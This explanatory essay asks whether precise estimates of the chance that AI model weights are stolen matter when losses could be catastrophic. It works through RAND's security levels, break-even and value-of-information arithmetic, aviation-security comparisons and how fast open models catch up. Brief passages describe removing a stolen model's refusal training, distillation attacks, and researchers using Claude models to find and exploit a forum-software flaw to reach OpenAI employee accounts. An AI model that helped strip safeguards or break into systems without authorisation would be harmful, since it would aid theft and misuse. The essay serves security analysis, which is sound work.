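# Whether precise breach probabilities matter when losses could be catastrophic

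## Theft of model weights and the probabilities attached to it

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their strongest models private, sell access to the running model, and must decide how heavily to guard the files. More protection lowers the chance of theft but costs money and slows down work. Nobody can say with confidence how high that chance is, and people who think about AI security disagree on whether knowing it would change much.

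### What a thief gets

Stealing a model's weights is attractive because the thief skips the data collection, research and training run, and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are two years old. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from them.

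Theft also removes most of the developer's safeguards. Many of these operate outside the model, where the developer can ban accounts, filter questions and answers, and search logs for signs of misuse. The developer can do none of this on the thief's own machines. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the stolen copy retains that training, but someone who holds the weights can alter them until the refusals stop. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the New York University cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls safeguards "effectively meaningless" once a user has the weights. He was talking about open-weight models, which their developers publish on purpose. The same applies to a stolen model, although its developer never decided it was safe to publish and cannot recall the copy.

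States are the obvious candidates to steal model weights. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a rival country that stole weights could erase years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. RAND's list of possible attackers also includes criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. These attackers would use a copy very differently. An industrial spy wants to save on research and has good reason to keep the model private, while a disgruntled employee might publish it online.

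Theft of weights is different from distillation, or extraction, a more common practice that often appears in the same news stories. In distillation, a company puts a great many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. This produces a new model that resembles the old one, but the company never obtains the original weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models". RAND counts extraction and distillation among its 38 attack routes (distinct ways of reaching the weights) because its study covers imitating a model as well as copying its weights. From here on, a breach means that someone obtains the weights themselves.

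### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale whose terms this discussion uses. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each class as the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns the middle level into a detailed list of controls, or individual protective measures.

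| Level | Attackers it should stop | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary cloud services and commercial security products supply much of it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Industry best practice, applied without gaps; does not cover insiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | RAND designed its 262 controls for adoption within six to 12 months |
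| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year | RAND lists the measures; they may require changes to data centres and cost significant productivity |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | "Currently not possible", in RAND's judgement of 2024 |

The entry for SL5 is old by this field's standards, but the difficulty clearly remains. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Here, "maximal protection" means security that aims to stop the most capable states, roughly SL5, together with the delays and limits on work that it brings.

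RAND's definitions of its security levels imply probabilities. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the class of attacker specified for its level. SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most operations by its class of attacker. RAND puts no number on "likely" or "most", and no level brings the chance of theft to zero.

Experts also disagree about how much protection the upper security levels add. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Both views imply that a developer gains nothing by moving from SL3 to SL5, while the views in between imply a range of gains.

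### What a breach probability is

Four quantities are enough to state the problem. The breach probability, *p*, is the chance that someone steals the weights within a year, given the protection now in place. The loss if stolen, *L*, is the harm that follows a theft, in money. The expected loss is the two multiplied together:

expected loss = *p* × *L*

The risk reduction, *r*, is the fraction by which a protective measure lowers the breach probability. The measure lowers the probability from *p* to (1 − *r*) × *p*, which reduces the expected annual loss by *r* × *p* × *L*.

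In an invented example, a developer would lose $10 billion of its own money if a rival got its weights, and the annual breach probability is 2%. The expected loss is $200 million a year, so a measure that halves the breach probability (*r* = 0.5) saves the developer $100 million a year in expectation. If including the harm to everyone else brings the loss to $1 trillion, the expected loss becomes $20 billion a year and the same measure is worth $10 billion a year, although the thieves and the defences are the same. Any figure for *L* therefore needs a statement of whose harm it includes.

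The risk reduction, *r*, is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the setting as well as the measure. RAND stresses that spending on one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. An excellent defence against remote intrusion has a small *r* if the most likely thief is a bribed employee.

The breach probability causes the most confusion. Suppose a consultant tells a developer's board that there is "a 5% chance of losing the weights".

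The 5% the consultant gave the board could mean a yearly breach probability of about 1%, 5% or 64%. If the consultant means 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is about 23%. If the 5% covers five years, the yearly figure is only about 1%. If it applies to each attempt, twenty independent attempts in a year give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Real attempts are not independent. A defence that stops one phishing campaign will tend to stop the next, which lowers the figure, though an attacker who learns from failure raises it again.

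If a consultant puts the probability of weight theft at five per cent, the reader still does not know which attacker or what defences the consultant assumed. Five per cent might be a sensible guess for organised criminals and far too low for a determined state.

RAND asked its experts to score the feasibility of each attack route from 1 to 5. The score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation by a given class of attacker succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it makes progress towards the weights, even if it falls well short of obtaining them. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. These choices are reasonable for comparing attack routes. But turning a low score into "5%" for the board of a developer at SL3 would be misleading, because the score describes a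 less protected company, counts partial progress as success and has no time period.

The board can use a statement like "5% within the next twelve months, from all attackers together, with today's controls". The figure may well be wrong, but the statement specifies the period, the attackers and the controls it covers.

### Three kinds of precision

People who argue about whether a breach probability should be "precise" often mean different things by the word.

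A "precise" breach probability sometimes means one that is correct to an order of magnitude, so that we know whether the chance of theft each year is nearer 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If the loss would be $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion a year, respectively. Estimating the order of magnitude requires a broad understanding of who is trying to steal the weights, how often they try, and what obstacles they face.

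Narrowing a range is more demanding. A developer that could only put the probability of theft between 1% and 20% might, after a year of testing its own defences and talking to intelligence agencies, narrow that to between 4% and 8%. Its best estimate may hardly change, but it would have less room to be wrong.

No amount of study will show whether the yearly probability of weight theft is 5% or 5.1%. Estimating a 5% yearly rate by counting thefts, with a standard error of a tenth of a percentage point, takes about 47,500 developer-years of observation, where a developer-year is one developer watched for one year. Motor insurers have data on that scale. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI models in 2025. At twelve developer-years per year, the count would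 take nearly four thousand years. The decimal places in a reported breach probability of 5.13% therefore come from calculation, not from observed thefts.

It is easy to win an argument against decimal places and believe one has shown that orders of magnitude don't matter either.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at AI companies and uneven security across the industry. No confirmed theft appears to have come to light since.

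RAND reported that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and perhaps twice, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. This appears to conflict with the preceding account, but much of the difference is probably in wording, since a leak can happen without a break-in when someone with permission to hold a copy passes it on. The distinction matters less for the breach probability than for headlines, because the developer loses control of the copy whether an insider or a hacker takes it.

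In the autumn of 2026, Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and for an account of their defences. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Full answers would be valuable because the number of attempts per year is one of the unknowns in any estimate of the probability of theft, although they would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

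A record with no thefts should reassure a developer less than one might think. Suppose that twelve developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 36 developer-years, and that no theft has occurred. If every developer's breach probability were 8% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts. By the usual statistical standard, then, the record rules out only breach probabilities above roughly 8% a year.

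That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. But copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If only one theft in four comes to light, the same clean record is compatible with a breach probability as high as about 32% a year. If only one in ten does, the limit rises to about 80%, and the record provides almost no evidence about the risk.

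There are also decent reasons to think the true figure has been low. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND points out that files this large are easier to monitor and harder to steal unnoticed. A company that can imitate a rival's model by asking it questions, or download a good open-weight model for free, has less need to steal one. Both options yield models weaker than the best closed ones, so they reduce the motive for theft but don't remove it.

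The past may be a poor guide to the risk of theft. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, broke into ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, including OpenAI employees' accounts with links to internal email. They used a flaw in the outside software that runs OpenAI's user forum. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, found the flaw but could not exploit it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night, and the researchers got in the next day. The work took less than three days, and one of them estimated that, working alone, he would have needed two to three months. They were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, which has since fixed this one. They did not come close to reaching the weights, and reading an employee's email is far short of moving terabytes out of a data centre. But access to employees'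 accounts is a plausible early step in a real theft, and if one new model can so greatly reduce the work of gaining it, a breach probability based on the years before 2026 may already be out of date.

The plausible range of breach probabilities is therefore wide. An informed person could defend an estimate of 0.5% a year for a leading developer, or one of 20%, without ignoring anything in the public record. The range is probably narrower for criminals than for states, because RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what weaker attackers can do.

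One side of the debate holds that when a loss could be catastrophic, any breach probability in that range already justifies maximal protection, so refining the estimate would change little. The other side holds that the estimate still determines how far up the scale a developer should go, which controls it should put in place first, and what a board or regulator will accept.

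## When a better estimate changes a decision

A better estimate of the breach probability is worth paying for only if it might change what the developer does. *The Value of Information in War*, an article on decision analysis, illustrates this with a $25 umbrella that would keep heavy rain from ruining a $500 suit. If the chance of heavy rain is 10%, going without the umbrella means an expected loss of $50, so the umbrella is worth buying. Suppose a better forecaster might put the chance at 8% or 40%. The umbrella is worth buying whenever the chance is above 5% ($25 divided by $500), so the owner should buy it either way, and the new forecast is worth nothing to them, however accurate it is.

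### The value of information

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) shows how to calculate what information is worth. The decision-maker starts with the option that looks best on present knowledge. If learning the true value of the unknown quantity would make another option better, the information is worth the difference between their payoffs; otherwise it is worth nothing. The average of these gains, weighted by how likely each true value is, is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most anyone should pay for a study of the quantity.

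Real studies give imperfect answers. To value one, the decision-maker finds the best option after each possible result and averages the gains over the original choice. This average is the expected value of imperfect information, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected value of "sample information". Subtracting the cost of the study gives its net gain.

### The break-even probability

A protective measure that costs *C* a year is worth buying when the reduction in expected loss, *r* × *p* × *L*, is greater than *C*. Dividing both by *r* × *L* gives the breach probability at which the measure just pays for itself:

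break-even probability = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Suppose that protection costs $0.5 billion a year and lowers the breach probability by 80% (*r* = 0.8). The developer thinks that *p* is either 1% or 30%, with equal probability. This spread is deliberately wide.

If the loss is $1 trillion, counting harm to everyone, then *r* × *L* is $800 billion and the break-even probability is 0.5/800, or 0.0625%. Even the lower estimate, 1%, is 16 times that. The developer should buy the protection whichever estimate of *p* is right, so finding out which one is right has no value for this decision.

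If the loss is $10 billion, counting only what the developer itself would lose, then *r* × *L* is $8 billion and the break-even probability is 0.5/8, or 6.25%. This is between the two estimates.

| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in expected loss | $0.08 billion | $2.40 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Cost of protection | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
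| Net benefit of protection | −$0.42 billion | $1.90 billion | $0.74 billion |

Given what it knows now, the developer should buy the protection, for an average net benefit of $0.74 billion a year. If it then learned that *p* was 30%, it would keep the protection. If it learned that *p* was 1%, it would cancel and save $0.42 billion a year. There is a 50% chance that *p* is 1%, so learning *p* is worth 0.5 × $0.42 billion, or $0.21 billion a year.

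Raiffa and Schlaifer have a shortcut for choices between two options whose payoffs change linearly with the unknown. Here, the shortcut is to multiply *r* × *L* by the average shortfall of *p* below break-even. The shortfall is 5.25 percentage points half the time and zero otherwise, so the result is 8 × 0.5 × 0.0525, which is again $0.21 billion. They also show that in such problems only the average of the unknown matters for the choice itself. A developer that was sure *p* was 15.5% would therefore buy the same protection as this one, but would pay nothing for a study.

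The 50–50 odds matter too. If the developer thought there was a 90% chance that *p* was 30%, learning the truth would be worth only $0.04 billion a year, since it would probably confirm the plan. The value peaks at about $0.34 billion when the chance of the higher figure is 18%, which puts the average of *p* right at break-even. Information is worth most to someone who can barely decide. (Decision theorists have other rules for people who refuse to put odds on the two values at all.)

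An imperfect study can be worth much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the developer hires testers and consults intelligence agencies, and the resulting study gives the right value of *p* 80% of the time. If the result is 1%, there is still a 20% chance that *p* is 30%, so the average is 6.8%. That is above 6.25%, and the developer should keep the protection. It should also keep it if the result is 30%, which means the study is worth nothing. At 90% accuracy, a result of 1% lowers the average to 3.9%, the developer cancels the protection, and the study is worth $94 million a year. The study must be more than about 82% accurate to be worth anything.

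A board may not be willing to stop paying for protection after one reassuring study. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend imagining a result in advance and asking whether one would accept the revised odds. In their example, a bettor gives odds of 3 to 1 on a Democratic win. By their calculation, a poll in which only 45 of 100 voters favour the Democrats should cut those odds to 6 to 4. If the bettor still wants to offer 3 to 1, he has to rethink either his original opinion or the weight he gives to polls. Similarly, a board that can't imagine cancelling the protection after a low estimate of breach probability should rethink either its original opinion or the weight it would give the study before commissioning it.

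Waiting for the answer also costs money. In the $10 billion case, protection brings an average net benefit of $0.74 billion a year, so a six-month delay costs $0.37 billion, which is more than a perfect answer is worth in a year. If the developer can cancel the protection later without much penalty, it should buy it now and run the study at the same time.

### Knowing the chance and knowing the outcome

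Knowing for certain whether it would rain would save the suit's owner $22.50 on average, because the owner would keep the $25 on the nine days in ten when it stays dry. This is much more than a forecast of 8% or 40% is worth, because a forecast gives only the probability of rain. Unfortunately, people use "expected value of perfect information" for the value of both kinds of knowledge.

Security Decision Science's online tutorial, *Value of Information for Security Decisions*, considers a company that can adopt one of two systems for preventing data theft or do nothing. It sets the annual chance of theft at 8% and calculates that perfect information is worth $86,325, which is what the company would gain by foreseeing whether a theft will happen and how much it will cost. Because the calculation keeps the 8% fixed, it does not measure the value of a better estimate of that chance.

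The difference is large in the weights example. Someone who could foresee thefts would save the developer the $0.5 billion cost of protection in the 84.5% of years when no theft was coming, or $0.42 billion a year on average. That saving is the same whether the loss is $10 billion or $1 trillion. So if the loss is $1 trillion, an analyst who follows the tutorial's method would report that perfect information is worth $0.42 billion a year, even though learning *p* is worth nothing. A board could easily take that number as a reason to commission a study of *p*.

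The tutorial also values a penetration test, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses. In its model, the test warns of 75% of coming thefts and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. This makes it worth about $26,000, roughly half the $50,000 price the tutorial mentions. Even that estimate is too high, because a real penetration test can show that someone could get in but reveals little about whether anyone will try.

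Security Decision Science is right about when such a test is useless. If the chance of theft is 2%, doing nothing remains the cheapest option even after a warning, so the test has no value. But the tutorial is wrong that improving a test brings diminishing returns. If the false alarm rate stays fixed, each extra percentage point in the detection rate adds at least as much value as the one before. Cheap, mediocre studies may therefore be worse value for money than they seem.

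### Which unknown to study

The values of *r* and *L* are also uncertain, and a developer could spend its research money on them instead of *p*. The engineer Ronald Howard addressed this kind of choice in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who answers questions about one unknown and leaves the others uncertain.

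In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. In convenient units, its cost of doing the work could be anything from zero to $96 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from zero to $192 million. Its best bid is $120 million, which gives an expected profit of $27 million. Learning its own cost would add only $1 million to that. Learning the lowest rival bid would add $27 million, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide. The rival bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it avoid some bad deals. Learning both would add $29 million, slightly more than the two separate values combined.

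The same exercise for model weights requires some invented ranges. Suppose the protection has a one-in-five chance of being useless and a four-in-five chance of stopping every theft, so *r* averages 0.8. Suppose also that *L* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 times its expected value. The table gives the annual value of learning each input alone.

| Input learned | Expected loss if stolen: $10 billion | Expected loss if stolen: $1 trillion |
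|---|---|---|
| Breach probability, *p* | $0.21 billion | Nothing |
| Risk reduction, *r* | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Loss if stolen, *L* | $0.19 billion | Nothing |

The table's rankings depend on guessed ranges, and other ranges would change them, but the right-hand column is less sensitive to those guesses. When the stakes are very large, moderate errors in *p* and *L* don't change the choice, but protection that doesn't work wastes money at any stakes. RAND's experts disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder a leading state, so a developer facing a trillion-dollar loss has more reason to test its defences than to refine its estimate of the threat.

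Douglas Hubbard, who helped popularise Howard's theory, claims that organisations tend to measure the wrong things. Howard's bidder would be an example if it hired cost accountants, as many real companies would, because a company's own costs are easier to study than its rivals' plans. The US Department of Homeland Security seems to be a real example. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) searched the department's documents and found one published numerical estimate of risk reduction. They found the likelihood of an attack described only in words such as "high" and "persistent". They concluded that the department studied the consequences of attacks and largely ignored the other inputs. It often gave a target up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences combined, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of attack, so a target that nobody would ever attack could still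 qualify for protection.

Hubbard's claim is about what organisations usually do, so evidence from a single government department can't establish it. A proper test would calculate the value of information for many decisions and compare it with what the organisations spent measuring each input. Howard's arithmetic does show that measuring the obvious thing may be nearly worthless, which is reason enough to do that calculation before paying for a study.

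### Air marshals and cockpit barriers

Break-even probabilities are most useful when nobody can agree on *p*. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) applies them to American defences against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It calculates how often terrorists would have to attempt such an attack for each defence to be worth its cost, instead of estimating how often they would attempt one. Analysts of homeland security rules increasingly use the same approach.

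They compared three defences. Air marshals, who are armed officers travelling as passengers, cost $1.2 billion a year, including about $250 million in seats the airlines give up. Secondary barriers are lightweight gates that block the way to the cockpit while its reinforced door is open. Fitting them to about 6,000 aircraft would cost roughly $200 million, or $13.5 million a year over the life of the aircraft. The third defence, a programme that trains pilots to carry guns, costs $22 million a year.

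Stewart and Mueller assumed that a successful attack would cause $50 billion in losses. They took $10 billion as a plausible low figure, based on the attack on the Pentagon, and $100 billion as a high one, based on the destruction at the World Trade Center. They also tested $200 billion, roughly the cost of all four hijackings. The last column below covers every combination they tried, except those in which the air marshals stop no attacks.

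| Defence | Cost per year | Extra attacks stopped | Break-even attacks per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.045 |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.003 to 0.22 |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 0.3 to 12 |

The ranges for barriers and air marshals do not overlap. An official who knew only that the rate was between one attack every 20 years and one every four years would know that the barriers were worth buying and the marshals were not. Stewart and Mueller also estimated that, with barriers in place and twice as many armed pilots, cutting the marshals' budget by three-quarters would save $900 million a year and let through about one more attack in a thousand.

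These thresholds need converting before they can be compared with a breach probability, because Stewart and Mueller measure risk reduction as a share of all attacks, including the roughly 93% that screening, cockpit doors and other defences would stop anyway. If *p* is the yearly chance of a hijacking that gets past those other defences, their assumptions imply an *r* of 0.75 for barriers and 0.1 for air marshals. The break-even probability is then about 0.04% a year for barriers and 24% for marshals. Stewart and Mueller also round up the marshals' contribution, which makes their figure for marshals slightly too favourable. A 24% threshold makes the case against marshals weaker than it appears from the headline figure of 2.4 attacks a year, but barriers are still far better value.

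In *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) then repeated the exercise with probability distributions in place of single estimates. They could be 90% sure that air marshals were worth the money only if there were more than 2.6 attacks a year. Barriers had a better than 90% chance of being worth the money at 0.06 attacks a year. However, even at 0.01 attacks a year, there was a 48% chance that a very risk-averse official would want to keep the marshals. Stewart and Mueller think that few government agencies, if any, are that risk-averse.

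Risk aversion also makes it harder to compare studies. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that two reasonable ways of ranking information for different decisions can disagree. One ranks information by how much it improves expected utility (a measure of how much outcomes matter to the decision-maker), and the other by the most the decision-maker would pay for it. The two rankings are certain to agree only if the decision-maker is neutral towards risk. A developer that could go bankrupt because of a theft is unlikely to be neutral, so the dollar values above are only a rough guide for it.

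The conclusions about aviation security depend heavily on the size of the loss. Mueller and Stewart found that all the extra American spending on homeland security since 2001 would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, to justify its cost. That figure assumes attacks like the attempted Times Square car bombing of 2010, which would have done limited damage. If one hijacking cost $1 trillion instead of $50 billion, the air marshals' break-even probability would fall from 24% a year to 1.2%, and many people would then want to keep the marshals.

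### Attackers who adapt

Stewart and Mueller cite work by the risk analysts Cox and Brown, who argue that methods designed for storms and engine failures work poorly for terrorism because terrorists choose their targets after seeing the defences. For example, if barriers protect the cockpit, the next group may bring a bomb instead.

Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less clever than this. They cite Kenney, a researcher who interviewed dozens of officials and intelligence agents and found that Islamist militants in Britain and Spain planned badly and often made mistakes. Such attackers' choice of targets looks more or less random to anyone trying to predict it. Stewart and Mueller also treat the attack probability as an output of their calculation, so they don't have to predict it. They concede, however, that terrorists may adapt to new defences.

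The evidence about incompetent militants doesn't apply to the intelligence services of a major state, which are among the most likely thieves of model weights. Leaving *p* open doesn't fully answer the objection either, because adaptation also affects *r*. If a control would have stopped 80% of last year's attempted thefts, but half of the thieves it stops now succeed by bribing an employee, the true risk reduction is 40%.

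Halving *r* doubles the break-even probability. In the $10 billion example, it rises from 6.25% to 12.5%, close to the developer's average estimate of 15.5%. In the $1 trillion example, it rises from 0.0625% to 0.125%, and the lower estimate of 1% is still eight times as high.

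## The argument that any plausible probability is enough

The case against refining the breach probability has five steps:

1. The loss from stolen weights would be enormous.
2. Even the lowest plausible breach probability is above the break-even probability.
3. Protection would work well enough to prevent a good share of thefts.
4. Protection costs little compared with the expected loss.
5. The developer should therefore choose the same protection at every probability in the plausible range, and effort spent on refining the estimate is wasted.

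The argument works for the trillion-dollar loss used earlier. Protection costs $0.5 billion a year and prevents 80% of thefts, so the break-even probability is 0.0625%. The lowest estimate an informed person could easily defend is about 0.5%, eight times the break-even probability. Anyone who accepts those numbers can buy the protection without knowing whether *p* is 0.5% or 20%.

The first four steps are not independent, though, because a mistake about the loss, the protection or its cost also makes the break-even probability wrong. If the loss is a tenth as large and the protection half as effective as assumed, the break-even probability rises to 1.25% and the argument no longer holds at the bottom of the range.

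The last step also contains two conclusions, that the developer should buy the protection and that it can stop estimating the breach probability. The first is easier to defend. An average estimate above break-even is enough to justify buying, as in the earlier $10 billion example, but the developer can stop estimating only if every probability it considers plausible is above break-even.

### Whose loss

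A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and counts only its own losses. At a breach probability of 0.5%, a theft would have to destroy $125 billion, a quarter of the company's value, for the protection to pay for itself. At 20%, a loss of about $3 billion would be enough. This developer needs to know roughly where *p* falls in that range. A government that counts a trillion dollars of harm to everyone doesn't need to know, because the protection would pay for itself even at 0.5%.

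In most cases, a theft probably would not destroy a quarter of a developer's value, because the developer would still have its model, customers and staff. The harm that could reach a trillion dollars, such as an attack on power grids or an engineered disease, would fall mostly on other people, which economists call an externality. Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do. He thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that a different one could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

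Some evidence suggests that developers weigh security by their own interests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said staff began warning OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The complaints are consistent with OpenAI counting only its own losses, but also with its managers thinking theft was unlikely.

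The same *p* can therefore justify protection when society's losses are counted but not when only the losses of the company paying for it are. Anyone who uses the argument to persuade a board has to show either that the company's own loss is large enough or that the board should count other people's losses. Regulation or legal liability could force the board to count some of those losses, although a bankrupt company cannot pay a trillion dollars in damages.

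### How long stolen weights stay dangerous

The loss should include only the harm that the theft adds. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, anyone who wants to do harm can download it, so a stolen copy of the older closed model adds little to what they could already do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long this takes. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Scores came from an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average had been three months.

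The true lag is probably longer. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing the two kinds of test, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of that difference may come from outside providers hosting open models incorrectly. Leading developers also hold back some of their strongest models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. A thief who took an unreleased model might keep a lead for much longer than four months.

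For hacking, where a stolen model could do damage quickly, estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier are slightly higher. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model.

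The argument can fail if open models catch up within months. Suppose a thief who kept an exclusive lead for ten years would cause $1 trillion of harm, spread evenly over that time. The next table shows how much of that harm occurs before open models catch up, and the resulting break-even probability for the same protection.

| Length of the thief's lead | Loss if stolen | Break-even probability |
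|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $33 billion | 1.9% |
| 7 months | $58 billion | 1.1% |
| 12 months | $100 billion | 0.63% |
| 15 months | $125 billion | 0.5% |
| 10 years | $1 trillion | 0.0625% |

If the lead is under 15 months, the break-even probability falls within the plausible range, so the developer needs a better estimate of *p*.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that harm is spread evenly over time. Someone who wants to release a disease or shut down a power grid needs to use the model only once. Epoch also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. If an attacker can work that quickly, seven months with a stronger model is a long time. If half of the trillion dollars came from one early act, the loss would stay above $500 billion however fast open models caught up.

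So the lag matters greatly to a thief who wants a commercial or military lead, and much less to one planning a single catastrophe. The lag may also change. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning by American agencies that six Chinese AI companies had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through large-scale distillation. Distillation lowers the value of stolen weights for now, because capabilities spread even when no weights are stolen. If developers managed to stop it, open models might fall further behind and a stolen copy would be worth more.

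### The lowest plausible probability

The argument also needs a lower bound on *p*, backed by reasons. The absence of known thefts puts an upper bound on *p*, but it is consistent with a breach probability of one in a million, so it doesn't help establish a lower one.

The lower bound on the probability has to come from judgement about who is attempting theft and what stands in their way. The Indian Express reported that in October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. The charge concerns a recorder and has not been tested in court. But if something like this happened at one of a dozen leading developers, one in a million is too low to be a credible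 estimate of the annual chance of theft.

It is much less clear that the floor is 0.5% and not 0.05%. That difference changes the conclusion even in the trillion-dollar example, where 0.05% is just below the break-even probability of 0.0625%. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. This is a reason to lower the estimate for OpenAI, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

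The argument thus requires the lowest plausible probability to be correct to about an order of magnitude. It only removes the need to narrow the range above that. If the lowest plausible probability were smaller, a defender of the argument could claim a larger loss, but decisions would then rest on tiny probabilities, which creates other problems.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley give reasons for the minimum probability their argument needs. They want the American government to spend more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. No such event has happened, so they can't estimate the probabilities from past cases. They argue that the estimates don't have to be very accurate: "It often suffices that the risks exceed some low value." For nuclear war, they put the chance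 this century at about 3% and call it reckless to suppose it is below 1%. Their reasons include the number of close calls in a single human lifetime and the incentives leaders have to take risks in a crisis.

Their main calculation needs a floor for the risk reduction and not for the risk itself. They list a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and claim that these would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the decade might go. The rest follows in four steps:

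- A catastrophe that kills five billion of fewer than nine billion people gives each American at least a 5/9 chance of dying.
- Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, out of 330 million.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year over ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

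Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers throughout, and the benefit is still greater than the cost. But if the measures lowered the risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, the benefit would be $323 billion, which is less than the cost. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that estimate and their preferred values for a life and for discounting, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. The exact figure therefore matters to readers who accept only the cautious estimate, though those who accept the better one can ignore it.

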